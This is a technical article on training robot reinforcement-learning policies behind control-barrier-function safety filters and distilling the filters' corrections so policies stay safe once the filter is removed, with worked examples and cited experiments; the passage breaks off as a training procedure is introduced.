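# Distilling safety-filter corrections into a standalone reinforcement learning policy

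## Safety filters and what a policy trained behind one fails to learn

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. Each action gets a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to raise later scores. On a physical robot the errors include collisions, so engineers often put a safety filter between the controller and the motors. The filter passes safe commands unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. It is either a rule or a small optimisation problem solved at every control step.

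The filter can stay in place for the robot's working life, or it can be used only during training and then removed, provided that the controller has by then learned to make the corrections itself. Researchers call this transfer distillation, the general term for training one system to reproduce another's outputs. Yang, Werner and colleagues (*CBF-RL*, 2025) used such a controller to send a humanoid robot around obstacles and up stairs with no filter running. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, 2026) flew up to five small quadrotors the same way.

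Ordinary training with the filter on does not produce such a controller. Once the filter is switched off, the trained controller can crash more often than one that never had a filter. This happens because information is lost inside the filter, as an example with one obstacle shows.

### Policies, critics and filters

The controller in reinforcement learning is a policy: a function, usually a neural network, that takes the state of the world (positions, velocities, sensor readings) and outputs an action. After each action the environment returns a reward, which is a single number. Training aims to raise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

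$$g_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\, r_{t+1+k} .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Most methods for robots train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the return from taking action $u$ in state $x$ and following the policy from the next step on. We write this estimate as $q(x,u)$.

Actor-critic algorithms, which train the two networks together, use the critic to decide how the policy should change. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ that outputs one definite action per state, the weights move in the direction

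$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\; \nabla_u q(x,u)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The right-hand factor measures how the estimated return would change if the action changed slightly. The left-hand factor translates that into a change of weights. If $q$ is constant along some direction of the action space, the right-hand factor is zero there, and the policy receives no signal to move along that direction however bad its action is.

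A safety filter takes the state and the policy's proposed action and returns a corrected action, which the robot executes. The gap is the difference between the proposed and corrected actions. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) define a perfect filter as one that always returns an action after which the agent can still stay safe forever, and that leaves the proposed action unchanged if it already meets this condition.

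Real filters approximate this in several ways. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a predictive filter, which simulates ahead with a model of the robot and checks that a safe route still exists. This takes a lot of computation at every step. The humanoid and quadrotor work both used a filter based on a control barrier function, which needs less computation.

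### The barrier condition

A control barrier function, or CBF, is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive where the state is safe and negative elsewhere. For a disc-shaped robot near a round obstacle, a distance will do:

$$h = \lVert p - c\rVert - (r_o + r + \rho).$$

Here $p$ is the robot's position, $c$ is the obstacle's centre, and $r$ and $r_o$ are their radii. The last term, $\rho$, is a margin of extra distance, so $h$ can fall slightly below zero before the robot touches the obstacle.

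The barrier condition limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\alpha h .$$

The designer chooses the gain $\alpha$, a positive number with units of one per second. The condition permits a fast approach far from the obstacle, where $h$ is large, and the permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. At $h = 0$ the robot may only slide along the boundary or back away. If $h$ obeys the condition, it stays at or above $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set remains in it.

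Computers act at intervals, which makes the guarantee slightly less rigorous. If the robot holds each velocity for a time $\Delta t$, the corresponding guarantee is $h_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h_t$. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that this holds exactly for distance barriers when the action is a velocity and $\alpha\Delta t$ is at most 1, because distance from a point is a convex function of position and a straight-line prediction of $h$ therefore never overestimates it. For barriers of other shapes, Yang and colleagues derive a similar bound with an added error term that vanishes as the time step shrinks, and they regard steps of up to about 0.01 seconds as small enough.

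If the action is the robot's velocity, $h$ changes at the rate $\nabla h \cdot u$, and the barrier condition becomes one linear inequality on the action:

$$a \cdot u \ge b, \qquad a = \nabla h(p), \qquad b = -\alpha h(p).$$

The inequality cuts the space of velocities in two along a straight line, with permitted velocities on one side. A filter that works by projection returns the permitted velocity closest to the proposed one. With a single inequality this needs no solver. When the proposal satisfies $a\cdot u \ge b$, the filter returns it. When it does not, the closest permitted point lies on the dividing line, and the shortest way to a line runs perpendicular to it, along $a$. So the answer has the form $u^{\text{safe}} = u + \lambda a$. Putting this into $a \cdot u^{\text{safe}} = b$ gives $\lambda = (b - a\cdot u)/\lVert a\rVert^2$, and therefore

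$$u^{\text{safe}} = u + \frac{b - a\cdot u}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\, a .$$

Yang and colleagues use this formula to filter 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. Running a numerical solver at every step instead would have slowed training badly.

### One agent, one obstacle

Suppose an agent moves in a plane with an obstacle directly to its right, and we treat the near side of the obstacle as flat. The first component of velocity points right and the second points up. The barrier value is $h = 0.1$ m and the gain is 3 per second. Each metre travelled to the right reduces $h$ by a metre, so $a = (-1, 0)$, and $b = -3 \times 0.1 = -0.3$. The barrier condition therefore limits the agent's rightward speed to 0.3 m/s.

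Suppose the policy proposes a velocity of (1.0, 0.5) m/s. Then $a \cdot u = -1.0$, which is 0.7 below the required minimum of $-0.3$. The filter adds $0.7 \times (-1, 0)$ and returns (0.3, 0.5) m/s. The gap between the proposed and returned velocities is 0.7 m/s, all in the rightward component.

With a control step of 0.05 seconds, one corrected step reduces $h$ to 0.085 m and the limit for the next step to 0.255 m/s. The agent keeps approaching, but more slowly at each step. At the uncorrected velocity, it would cover the whole 0.1 m in two steps. Gadipudi and colleagues use a gain of 3 and a margin of 0.075 m around obstacles. With that margin, the uncorrected agent would hit the obstacle after 0.175 seconds.

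The gain sets how cautious the filter is. A gain of 20 would permit 2 m/s here, and the agent would land exactly on $h = 0$ after one step. A filter can't be more permissive than that for an agent that can stop instantly, and the perfect filter of Oh and colleagues would do the same in this state. A gain of 3 makes the agent approach more slowly and gently.

### Reasons to take the filter out

In the example, the filter takes only a few multiplications, so computing time is no reason to remove it. Computing time matters more when several constraints are active at once, because the projection then becomes a quadratic program (minimise a squared distance subject to linear inequalities), which generally needs an iterative solver. In a team of robots, every pair adds a constraint, so three robots have 3 pairwise constraints and twenty have 190. Each of these constraints involves the velocities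 of both robots, so the whole team shares one program.

Gadipudi and colleagues timed the joint filter and their trained policy on a single processor thread. The filter took 0.3 ms per step for three agents and 16.9 ms for twenty, about a third of the 50 ms control period. The policy took 0.6 ms per agent at every team size. The filter is therefore faster than the policy for three agents, and speed alone would justify removing it only for teams of more than twenty or for faster control loops.

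Communication is the stronger reason. The joint filter cannot start until every agent's state and proposed action have been collected in one place, and the 16.9 ms does not include that collection time. A policy that acts only on its own robot's sensor readings needs no radio link or central computer.

A lone robot may also lack the information needed to compute $h$. In the stair-climbing experiments of Yang and colleagues, the barrier $h$ is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next stair. The simulator provides this distance exactly, but the real robot climbed using only its joint and balance sensors, without perceiving the terrain, so it could not compute $h$. Where a robot can estimate $h$, the estimate is noisy, and the filter corrects for an obstacle in slightly the wrong place. Yang and colleagues cite this noise and the tight limits on on-board computing as their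 reasons for filtering only in simulation.

However, a robot that can compute its safety filter reliably on board has little to gain from removing it. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues fitted a drone policy and its filter into about 36 KiB of storage on a small microcontroller. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that keep the same filter in training and in use, and so learn to avoid needless corrections.

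### What filtered training guarantees, and for whom

The case for using a filter during training is much less contested. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that it eliminated constraint violations while their quadrotor policies learned, and that the policies needed fewer trials because none were wasted on crashes. It also fixes a problem with adding the filter only after training. A policy trained without the filter may repeatedly choose actions that the filter has to correct, which makes the robot jerk back and forth. Control engineers call this chattering.

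Oh and colleagues provide theoretical support for this practice. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the policy sees the result of its action but not the filter's correction. A perfect filter keeps every training trajectory safe, whatever the learning algorithm. Algorithms that converge in ordinary environments also converge in the filtered one. A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best safe policy, as long as the optimal policy runs with the same filter.

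The final condition matters to anyone who wants to remove the filter, because the guarantee applies to the policy and filter together. In the example, a policy that proposes a rightward speed of 0.3 m/s and one that proposes 2 m/s end up executing the same velocity. They earn the same return, and if one is optimal in the filtered environment, so is the other. Without the filter, the first approaches the obstacle gently and the second hits it in under a tenth of a second. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) states that such training enforces safety on the filtered action, so the unfiltered policy does not inherit the guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also warn that the agent may come to depend on the filter, but they accept this risk because their drones keep the filter.

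### Action aliasing and the flat critic

An optimal policy could still happen to be safe. Whether training steers towards such a policy depends on the critic's signal, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses. If a line leaves the set of safe actions at a right angle to the boundary, the filter maps every unsafe action on that line to the point where the line crosses the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The aliased actions all lead to the same next state and the same reward.

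For the agent beside the obstacle, the line runs horizontally through (0.3, 0.5). Proposals of (0.4, 0.5), (1.0, 0.5) and (2.0, 0.5) all lie on it and become (0.3, 0.5). The loss is greater at a corner, where two constraints meet. If a second obstacle is above the agent at the same distance, every proposal with both components above 0.3 becomes (0.3, 0.3).

What happens to the critic follows in one line. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes next:

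$$q(x,u) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v(x')\big],$$

where $v(x')$ is the expected return from the next state $x'$. Aliased actions share both $r$ and $x'$, so they share $q$. In the example every rightward speed above 0.3 m/s earns the same return, and a graph of $q$ against rightward speed becomes a horizontal line from 0.3 onwards. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

At a proposal of (1.0, 0.5), the derivative of $q$ with respect to upward speed is generally not zero, so the policy keeps learning how to steer past the obstacle. But $q$ is flat in rightward speed there, so that derivative is zero and the update doesn't lower the 1.0 towards 0.3. The policy's rightward speed in this state therefore depends on its initial weights and on what it learned in other states. It probably learned to go fast in open space far from obstacles, where speed earns more reward.

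Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated quadrotor that has to keep its balance. They fixed one state, trained a critic on random actions, and updated a policy for 50 steps to increase the critic's estimate. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy ended outside the safe set, and projecting its final action into the set still did not give the best action. Safety and the task did not conflict in this state, so the flat critic alone caused the failure.

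Many algorithms use policies that draw each action at random from a bell curve and adjust the curve's mean. They compare actions by their advantage, the value of an action minus the average value of the state, which is flat wherever $q$ is flat. In the example, training such a policy pushes its mean speed well past the safe limit. Suppose the goal lies to the right, so that value rises linearly with speed up to the limit of 0.3 m/s. The slope of the expected return with respect to the mean speed is then proportional to the probability of drawing a speed below 0.3 m/s, which is never negative. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, that probability is one half when the mean is at the limit and still about 2% when the mean has reached 0.7 m/s. The mean therefore keeps rising, and slows down only because the draws below the limit, which carry the signal, become rare.

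These results assume an accurate critic, but a learned critic has errors. Markgraf and colleagues point out that these errors may reduce the problem, since an imperfect estimate is seldom perfectly flat. In their experiments, deterministic policies converged without trouble when the filter was part of the environment. But those tests measured return with the filter still on. Once the filter is removed, whether the critic's errors help depends on their direction. The true return rises with speed up to 0.3 m/s and then levels off. A smooth network fitted to this curve may well keep sloping upward somewhat past that point, which would push the policy towards higher speeds.

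Even a critic that is perfectly accurate for the filtered environment would mislead the policy about the unfiltered one. It assigns 1.0 m/s the same value as 0.3 m/s, which is correct while the filter runs and badly wrong afterwards. Gadipudi and colleagues describe this as overvaluing unsafe actions whose consequences the filter has masked. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that some algorithms let the designer store the corrected action in the training data instead of the proposed one. The critic then has no data about 1.0 m/s in this state, so its estimate there is a guess.

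### Switching the filter off

Yang and colleagues tested how a policy trained with a safety filter performs without it. Their agent controls its velocity to cross a square world to a goal while avoiding round obstacles and the walls. The start, goal and obstacles change randomly each episode. They trained one policy with the filter and another without it, using the same ordinary reward for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. In 1,000 random test worlds, the filter-trained policy succeeded 98.8% of the time with its filter running and 38.7% of the time without it. The policy that never had a filter succeeded 51.4% of the time.

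The fall of 60 points shows that the filter had been doing most of the collision avoidance. The filter-trained policy also finished almost 13 points below the policy trained without a filter, which is stronger evidence of the problem. The unfiltered policy was a weak baseline, because its reward deducted 1 point for a collision and gave 20 for a full-speed step straight towards the goal. But it did crash in training, and the crashes had some effect on its behaviour. The difference between the two policies is more than five times its standard error, so chance in the choice of test worlds cannot explain it. Chance in training might explain part of it, since Yang and colleagues give one figure per method and no spread over repeated runs. The training curves would not have revealed the problem, because the filter-trained policy learned fast and stayed safe throughout training.

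A harder task produced a more extreme result. Gadipudi and colleagues used the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm to train teams of three agents behind a joint filter. The agents cross paths among four obstacles, and they control their acceleration, so they cannot stop instantly. With the filter removed, 98.3% of test episodes contained a collision, across three training runs with 100 test episodes each. Every agent still reached its goal, but the policy had learned almost nothing about avoiding collisions.

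The drones of Findeisen and colleagues show a milder form of this problem, which their training method helps explain. Their policies learned to fly through narrow mazes by copying an expert controller, with no reward and no critic. Training compared the filtered output with the expert's action, which is open to the same aliasing because changing a proposal above the limit doesn't change the output. To counter this, the researchers added a small term that compares the proposal itself with the expert's action. Over three sizes of training set, the drones reached the goal in 288 of 324 flights with the filter on and in 204 with it bypassed. Only six of the bypassed flights touched a wall, all at the same bend and from one training run. The other failed flights ran out of time.

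Policies trained and flown without a filter reached the goal in 282 flights and touched no walls. The filter-trained policy therefore does worse without its filter than a policy that never had one, as Yang and colleagues also found in a different task with a different kind of training. The direct comparison with the expert seems to have prevented most of the crashes, but the policy still depended on its filter.

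### Restoring the missing signal

Three kinds of remedy give the policy back some information about the correction. The first, imitation, trains the policy to copy the corrected action. For the agent beside the obstacle, the target is (0.3, 0.5), and training on the error of 0.7 m/s moves the proposed action directly towards it.

A penalty on the gap changes the reward instead. Subtracting the squared gap at each step lowers the reward by 0.49 for a proposal of 1.0 m/s and leaves it unchanged for a proposal of 0.3 m/s. The critic's estimates, which were flat outside the safe set, then slope up toward it. Yang and colleagues combine such a penalty with the filter in their full method.

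The remaining methods make the filter part of the policy and pass gradients through it, so each update accounts for how the corrected action changes with the proposed one. Aliasing is still a problem because, above 0.3 m/s, changing the proposed rightward speed does not change the corrected action, so the gradient through the filter with respect to that speed is zero. These methods therefore usually need an extra term in the loss.

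All three work only in states that occur in the training data, and the filter also limits which states occur. With the filter on, the agent in the example approaches the obstacle ever more slowly and never reaches $h = 0$. Gadipudi and colleagues identify the missing near-collision states as a separate cause of failure, which persists even when the policy learns only from corrected actions. Suppose the trained policy makes a modest error and moves right at 0.5 m/s where the filter would have allowed 0.3. Within 0.2 seconds it crosses $h = 0$ into states missing from its training data, where it must extrapolate.

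## Choosing the filter and the labels to copy

All three remedies move the policy towards the filter's output, so they also copy the filter's mistakes. A running filter can correct the robot again at every control step, but a policy that has copied a bad correction repeats it with no filter running to correct the robot.

A label is a corrected action used as a training target. It depends on both the filter and the proposed action the filter receives, and either can make the label bad.

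### States with no safe action

An agent that controls its velocity can always satisfy the barrier condition inside the safe set, because standing still satisfies it for every obstacle at once. If the agent controls its acceleration instead, it may be moving too fast to satisfy the condition even with the hardest braking allowed.

For such agents Gadipudi and colleagues apply the barrier condition twice. They define $\psi = \dot h + \alpha_1 h$, which is negative when the agent approaches too fast for its distance, and then require $\dot\psi \ge -\alpha_2\psi$. Take the agent beside the flat obstacle again, now moving right at speed $v$ with rightward acceleration $u$. Since $\dot h = -v$ and $\ddot h = -u$, the requirement becomes

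$$u \;\le\; \alpha_1\alpha_2\, h - (\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\, v .$$

Their gains are 2 and 4 per second, which gives $u \le 8h - 6v$, and their agents can brake at no more than 6 m/s². At $h = 0.1$ m and a speed of 1 m/s, the agent must brake at 5.2 m/s², which is within its limit. At 1.3 m/s it would have to brake at 7 m/s², which is more than it can do. Full braking stops it in 0.14 m, which is past $h = 0$ but inside the 0.1 m margin. At 2 m/s it needs 0.33 m to stop and the obstacle is 0.2 m away, so it will collide whatever the label is.

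The filter still has to return an action in these states, so Gadipudi and colleagues add a slack variable $s \ge 0$, which relaxes the constraint to $a\cdot u + s \ge b$, and penalize it by $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}s^2$, with $\kappa = 10^4$. When the agent can meet the constraint, the slack is negligible. For example, a correction of 10 m/s² leaves a violation of about 0.001 m/s². When the agent can't meet it, the slack covers the whole shortfall, which is 1 m/s² in the second case above and 5.2 m/s² in the third. In both cases the label is full braking, which violates the constraint the policy is meant to learn.

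These violations also appeared in the trained policies. Gadipudi and colleagues deliberately included approaches that no permitted acceleration could stop among their training states. On those training states, every policy that had learned from the labels broke the constraint by 1.15 to 1.25 m/s² (root mean square), however closely it matched them. In the states their main three-agent policy visited once deployed, the figure was 0.06 m/s². The slack is worth storing with each label, because without it a bad label can't be distinguished from a badly learned one.

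Full braking is still sensible to copy when one obstacle lies ahead. When several constraints can't be met, minimising the squared shortfalls at one instant is a cruder rule. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a learned filter that falls back on the action with the lowest predicted peak harm over the whole future. When a hard push sent a humanoid towards a protected area that stood for a person, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the area. In simulated episodes where every method failed, the average intrusion was 0.153 m with this filter, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 m with simpler barrier filters. That difference is small compared with the variation between episodes. The robot also kept its filter, so nobody has shown that a policy can learn such falls from labels alone.

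### Strict and lax filters

The optimality result of Oh and colleagues assumes a filter that leaves an action unchanged whenever the agent could stay safe after taking it. If a filter also rejects safe actions, the best policy trained with it is only the best among those limited to the actions it permits. An engineer can loosen the filter later if it is still in use, but a policy that has copied its labels has to be retrained.

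Zhang and colleagues measured how much caution reduced a simulated humanoid's performance as it walked near protected areas. The barrier filter was on throughout the test and adjusted only the robot's walking velocity.

| Barrier gain | Safe episodes | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |

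The strictest setting reduced the return by 14% compared with using no filter. Raising the gain from 1 to 5 barely increased the return and made about one episode in twenty unsafe.

A filter with the wrong model of the robot can be too strict in some states and too lax in others. The filter in the table assumes that velocity can change instantly. Zhang and colleagues also tested this kind of filter on an agent that had to stay within one unit of the origin, with a maximum acceleration of 1. At distance $d$ from the boundary, that agent can still stop from any speed up to $\sqrt{2d}$. With a gain of 3, the filter allows speeds up to $3d$. At $d = 0.5$, it allows a speed of 1.5, although the agent can only stop in time from 1.0 or less. At $d = 0.1$, it limits the speed to 0.3, although 0.45 would be safe. No episode with this gain stayed safe. A gain of 0.5 kept 99.95% of episodes safe, but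 the return was −241, compared with −219 for the analytical optimum.

How the filter corrects unsafe actions also matters. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. One filter switched to a cautious fallback policy whenever the proposed action looked unsafe. It prevented every spill, but the arm succeeded in only 38% of trials, the same rate as with no filter. A filter that chose an acceptable action close to the proposed one raised success to 80%. A policy trained on labels from the first filter would mostly have learned to hold still.

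Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available, but their advice is for a filter that stays on. For labels, I would use a somewhat stricter filter to leave room for the errors that copying will introduce. For the agent 0.1 m from the obstacle, a gain of 20 leaves no such room, so a policy that copies the label but moves 0.2 m/s too fast overshoots $h = 0$ in one step. With a stricter gain of 3, the same error leaves the agent at $h = 0.075$ m.

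### The controller behind the label

A projection filter removes the unsafe part of a proposal and keeps the rest, so everything a label contains about the task comes from the proposal. Proposals often come from a hand-written reference controller that steers toward the goal.

Suppose the goal lies directly behind the obstacle. The reference action is (1, 0), the filter reduces it to (0.3, 0), and the label shrinks further at each step. Every label is safe, but a policy trained on them learns to creep up to the obstacle and stay there. Gadipudi and colleagues avoid this deadlock by adding a sideways component, always clockwise, when a nearby obstacle is in the way.

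Even a good reference limits what imitation can achieve. In their hardest training scenes, with three agents and four obstacles, a policy trained only on the labels brought 93.2% of agents to their goals. They report that the filter itself reaches only 95% there and attribute this limit to the scenes. But when they gave the reward more weight relative to the labels, the policy reached 97.9% without collisions, so part of the limit must have come from the filter. However, in teams of sixteen, which the policy had never trained in, the same setting led to collisions in 36% of episodes, compared with 2% for imitation alone.

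### When averaging labels is safe

A network trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of the training labels for a given input. Labels for the same state can differ because the filter received different proposed actions. Networks also blend the labels of neighbouring states.

If the labels come from a barrier filter, their average still satisfies the filter's constraint, provided that the policy sees everything the constraint depends on. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ both satisfy $a\cdot u \ge b$, then so does any average of them, because its value of $a\cdot u$ lies between $a\cdot u_1$ and $a\cdot u_2$. The same holds for several linear constraints together. The set of actions that satisfy them is convex, which means that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. For example, if the labels beside the flat obstacle are (0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.5), their average, (0.3,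 0), obeys the speed limit but makes no progress around the obstacle.

The condition on what the policy observes is easy to break. For obstacles at $h = 0.1$ m and $h = 0.5$ m, the labels are 0.3 and 1.5 m/s. If the policy's sensors cannot distinguish the two cases, it may learn the average, 0.9 m/s, which is three times the limit in the nearer case.

Averaging can also fail with perfect sensing, if the filter chooses between separate manoeuvres. Suppose an obstacle is 0.6 m ahead of a robot, which must move at least 0.5 m to one side to clear it. The filter swerves left with velocity (0.6, 0.8) or right with (0.6, −0.8), where the first component now points forward. Either way, the robot is 0.8 m to the side when it reaches the obstacle after one second, so it clears it. If half the labels go each way, their average is (0.6, 0), which sends the robot straight into the obstacle.

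When the labels are split evenly between left and right swerves, their average leads to a crash but has a lower training loss than committing to the left swerve. The average has a mean squared error of 0.64, compared with 1.28 for the left swerve, which is 1.6 m/s away from half the labels. The average clears the obstacle only if more than about 81% of the labels agree.

A fixed rule, such as swerving left from anywhere left of the centre line and right otherwise, gives each state a single label, but the label jumps at the line. A network with continuous outputs must pass through zero sideways speed somewhere between the two swerves. Suppose it blends them linearly over a strip half a metre wide. The robot steers harder as it drifts off centre, so most starts recover, and only those within about 3 cm of the line collide. Narrowing the strip to 10 cm reduces that distance to a tenth of a millimetre,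 but some starts will still collide however sharply the network switches.

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the failure on a real mobile robot. Under a continuous policy, the robot avoided a central obstacle when it started from either side but hit the obstacle when it started from the middle. The paper also proves that no continuous policy can reach the goal safely from every start if the possible starts surround an obstacle and the goal region does not. A robot that can stop may still avoid the collision, but it won't reach the goal. The policies learned from reward rather than labels, so the evidence concerns continuous networks in general, and it is an inference that a network trained on swerve labels would average them. In the paper's simulations, tests from random starts missed the problem because it affects so few starts.

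Their remedy is a network that outputs several weighted candidate actions, and the robot executes the one with the largest weight. A simpler precaution is to always pass on the same side, so that the labels agree near the centre line. The clockwise rule of Gadipudi and colleagues has this effect, although they introduced it to prevent deadlock.

### Labels that depend on another robot's plans

The joint filter's labels can depend on the action every robot in the team proposes, but a policy limited to its own robot's sensors has no access to the other robots' proposals.

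Consider robots $i$ and $j$ with proposed velocities $r_i$ and $r_j$, and let $n$ be the unit vector pointing from $j$ to $i$. The barrier condition limits how fast they may close on each other: $n\cdot(u_i - u_j) \ge -\alpha h$. When the proposals break this limit, projection splits the correction equally, and robot $i$ gets the label

$$y_i = r_i - \tfrac12\big(\alpha h + n\cdot r_i - n\cdot r_j\big)\,n .$$

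The last term in the bracket comes from the velocity the other robot proposes. Let $h = 0.2$ m and $\alpha = 3$ per second, so that the robots may close at up to 0.6 m/s, and suppose robot $i$ proposes to move at 1 m/s straight towards $j$. If $j$ proposes the same speed towards $i$, they would close at 2 m/s, which is 1.4 m/s too fast. Each robot gives up half of the excess, so the label for $i$ is 0.3 m/s. If $j$ instead proposes to stand still, the excess is only 0.4 m/s, so the label for $i$ is 0.8 m/s and $j$ has to back away at 0.2 m/s.

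If robot $i$ cannot tell these cases apart and they are equally likely, its best guess is 0.55 m/s, which is wrong by 0.25 either way. Gadipudi and colleagues prove the general statement for robots that control their velocity. When this constraint is the only active one, every policy that acts on its own observation $o_i$ has an error of at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(o_i) - y_i\rVert^2 \,\big|\, o_i\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac14 \operatorname{Var}\big(n\cdot r_j \,\big|\, o_i\big).$$

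The label includes half of the unseen quantity, so even the best prediction of that quantity, its mean, leaves a mean squared error in the label equal to a quarter of the quantity's variance. Better observations can reduce this error, but more data or a larger network cannot. Their velocity-controlled robots, for example, observe each neighbour's last action.

The guess is also unsafe. If both robots have a desired speed of 1 m/s and both output 0.55 m/s, they approach each other at 1.1 m/s, above the 0.6 m/s limit. Averaging fails here even though the joint constraint is convex, because the speeds that are safe for one robot depend on the other's speed.

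The solution is to give each robot half of the constraint. Robot $i$ must satisfy $n\cdot u_i \ge -\tfrac12\alpha h$, and robot $j$ must satisfy the same condition with $n$ reversed. In the example, each robot may approach the other at up to 0.3 m/s. The two halves add up to the original constraint, and each robot can check its half from its own action and its own readings of $h$ and $n$. So a policy can be safe without matching the label. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that no two robots collide if each keeps the violation of its half below $\tfrac12\alpha\rho_{\text{pair}}$ at every step, where $\rho_{\text{pair}}$ is the margin between robots. With their margin of 0.2 m, the violation must stay below 0.3 m/s. During training, they keep the joint filter's labels and add a penalty when a robot violates its half.

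Splitting the constraint gives each robot less freedom to move. Robot $i$ may now approach a stationary neighbour at 0.3 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s. The sensors must also reach far enough that a robot outside their range cannot yet restrict robot $i$'s motion. Gadipudi and colleagues chose a range of 2.5 m, where the split constraint permits an approach speed of 3.0 m/s, slightly above their robots' top speed of 2.83 m/s.

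### Errors in learned filters

Engineers train a safety critic for tasks where they cannot write down a barrier function, such as keeping sweets from spilling. The critic is a network that predicts from a state and an action how bad the worst future moment will be. The filter accepts actions whose predicted harm is below a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues fit their critic to the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,m(x) + \gamma \max\{m(x),\; q_m(x',u')\},$$

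where $m$ is a harm score (positive in a violation), $q_m$ is the critic, $x'$ is the next state, and $u'$ is the action that a backup policy would take there. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes training stable but weakens warnings about distant harm. Suppose the present harm score is −1 and an unavoidable violation will score +0.5. With $\gamma = 0.95$, even a perfectly trained critic rates the state as safe if the violation is eight or more steps away. A discount factor closer to 1 pushes this horizon further out.

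Gaps in the training data cause further errors. Nakamura and colleagues found that a critic trained only on a cautious policy's behaviour misjudged the task policy's actions. With that critic, their arm moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. Adding data from a task-oriented policy made it safer and steadier. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed the backup policy's data, average safety on their simplest task fell from 100% to 84%. The spread over three training runs is consistent with two perfect runs and one at about 52%, so the loss may be rare but severe. A critic evidently needs both kinds of data. Its training data also needs to retain old failures. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* that unsafe examples become rare as the policy improves, and that the critic can forget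 them.

Filters that work from camera images add another source of error because they use a compressed representation of the scene. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes how a safe and an unsafe state can share one representation, so the filter must treat them alike. It also measures the share of safe transitions affected by this, which is a useful check on the filter's permissiveness before copying its labels. If the filter also predicts future images, prediction errors can make it overconfident in unsafe regions, according to *When World Models Lie* (2026).

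These errors matter even with the filter running. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, policies broke a safety rule in 10 to 12% of simulated games between four-legged robots, even though the learned filter stayed on.

Optimisation can make a critic's errors do more harm than their average rate suggests. Suppose that twenty unsafe actions would each earn extra reward, and that the critic wrongly passes each with a probability of 5%, independently. The chance that it passes at least one is 64%, and a policy trained to maximise reward will tend to settle on an action that passes. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that errors in an ordinary critic do less damage because the policy needs only the right ranking of actions. A safety critic, however, must place each action on the correct side of a threshold.

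Experiments have shown a closely related effect. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy trained to lower a learned estimate of safety cost ended up with severely underestimated costs and frequent violations. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still list biased cost estimates among the causes of violations in such methods. Those policies optimized the cost estimate directly, whereas a policy behind a filter optimizes reward, and the critic is used only to accept or reject its actions. Applying the result to filtered policies is therefore an inference, and none of these experiments tested a policy after removing its filter. Copying labels for a fixed reference controller stops the policy from steering the search toward the critic's errors, but a filter that searches for an action its critic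 accepts can still choose one that the critic wrongly rates as safe.

The usual defence is to make the critic overestimate the chance of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trained the critic to do this, and later methods train several critics and use the more pessimistic estimates. This makes the filter stricter, which has the drawbacks described above.

A filter that runs only during training can also use a slower check. Oh and colleagues compared two filters for a simulated car, each built on a learned fallback policy and its critic. One relied on the critic's score and let some violations through. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill. This second filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The method needs an accurate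 simulator and a state that is certainly safe. Stopping gives a car such a state, but not a humanoid in mid-stride.

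## Imitating corrected actions

Once a filter gives labels worth copying, supervised learning is the simplest way to copy them. Every filtered training step already pairs a state with the corrected action that the robot executed there. The policy trains on these pairs by minimising the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{im}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal B}\big[\,w\,\lVert \pi_\theta(x)-u^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2\big],$$

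where $\mathcal B$ is the stored data and $w$ is a weight for each step, equal to 1 in the plain version. The gradient passes through neither the critic nor the filter, so aliasing cannot flatten it. For the agent that proposes 1.0 m/s where the label is 0.3 m/s, the slope of the loss in rightward speed is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, and it reaches zero only when the proposal matches the label.

### From the training log to the loss

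The procedure below follows Gadipudi and colleagues in what it stores and how it weights, with a few precautions added.

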